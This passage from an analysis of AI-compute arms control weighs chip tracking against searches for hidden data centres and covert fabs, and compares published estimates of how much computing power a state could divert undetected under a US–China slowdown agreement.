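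Scher and Thiergart argue that verification should track chips instead of relying on the discovery of secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and easy to monitor. They think that covertly building such a supply chain would be very difficult. This argument is weaker for a state with existing fabs, stockpiled tools and its own memory maker, which needs only one more plant and can draw on its declared industry for the rest. Tracking chips also depends on inspectors knowing about every place that makes them, so a secret fab would undermine the method that Scher and Thiergart consider most reliable.

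Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert fabs for frontier chips infeasible for now. They argue that even once such fabs become feasible, searches for hidden data centres will fail before searches for hidden fabs do, because the data centres that matter will be smaller than the fabs. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

Their ranking is plausible for a plant like A. It is less convincing for plant B, which is bigger than a 10-megawatt data centre but lacks the oversized cooling equipment that makes the data centre stand out. A missed fab would also add more chips every year, whereas a missed data centre has a fixed number. The claim of infeasibility seems to assume that the builder wants the best chips, but 7 nm ones might be enough.

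The most specific published estimate concerns chips that already exist. It comes from a supplement on covert projects to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal written as a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of superintelligence. As quoted by a reader of the plan, the supplement estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million.

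Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains that inspectors would trace existing chips through sales records and find about 98.5% of them. To track new chips, the plan would put auditors in the known factories. A secret fab would escape those auditors, so the estimate does not cover it. At full output, plant B would take almost five years to match the median diversion, so a state that wanted chips quickly would do better to hide some it already had. The fab would matter more in a long agreement, because it could keep adding to the hidden stock and replace chips that failed.

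The diversion estimate could be too low, partly because it assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling equals about a third of China's total computing power, which suggests that enforcement has so far been much worse than the plan assumes. Koopmanschap and Barten offer a cruder bound. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is 5% of the total, more than three times the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The two figures measure different things, since the 5% covers owners in every country and relies on public information, but the gap shows how much such estimates depend on the quality of the search.

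The estimate could also overstate how much would go unnoticed. "Unambiguous evidence" is close to what the calculation for fabs calls proof, so the United States might suspect a diversion of that size well before it could prove one. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, writes that many of the project's team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. He thinks further work could improve the analysis considerably.
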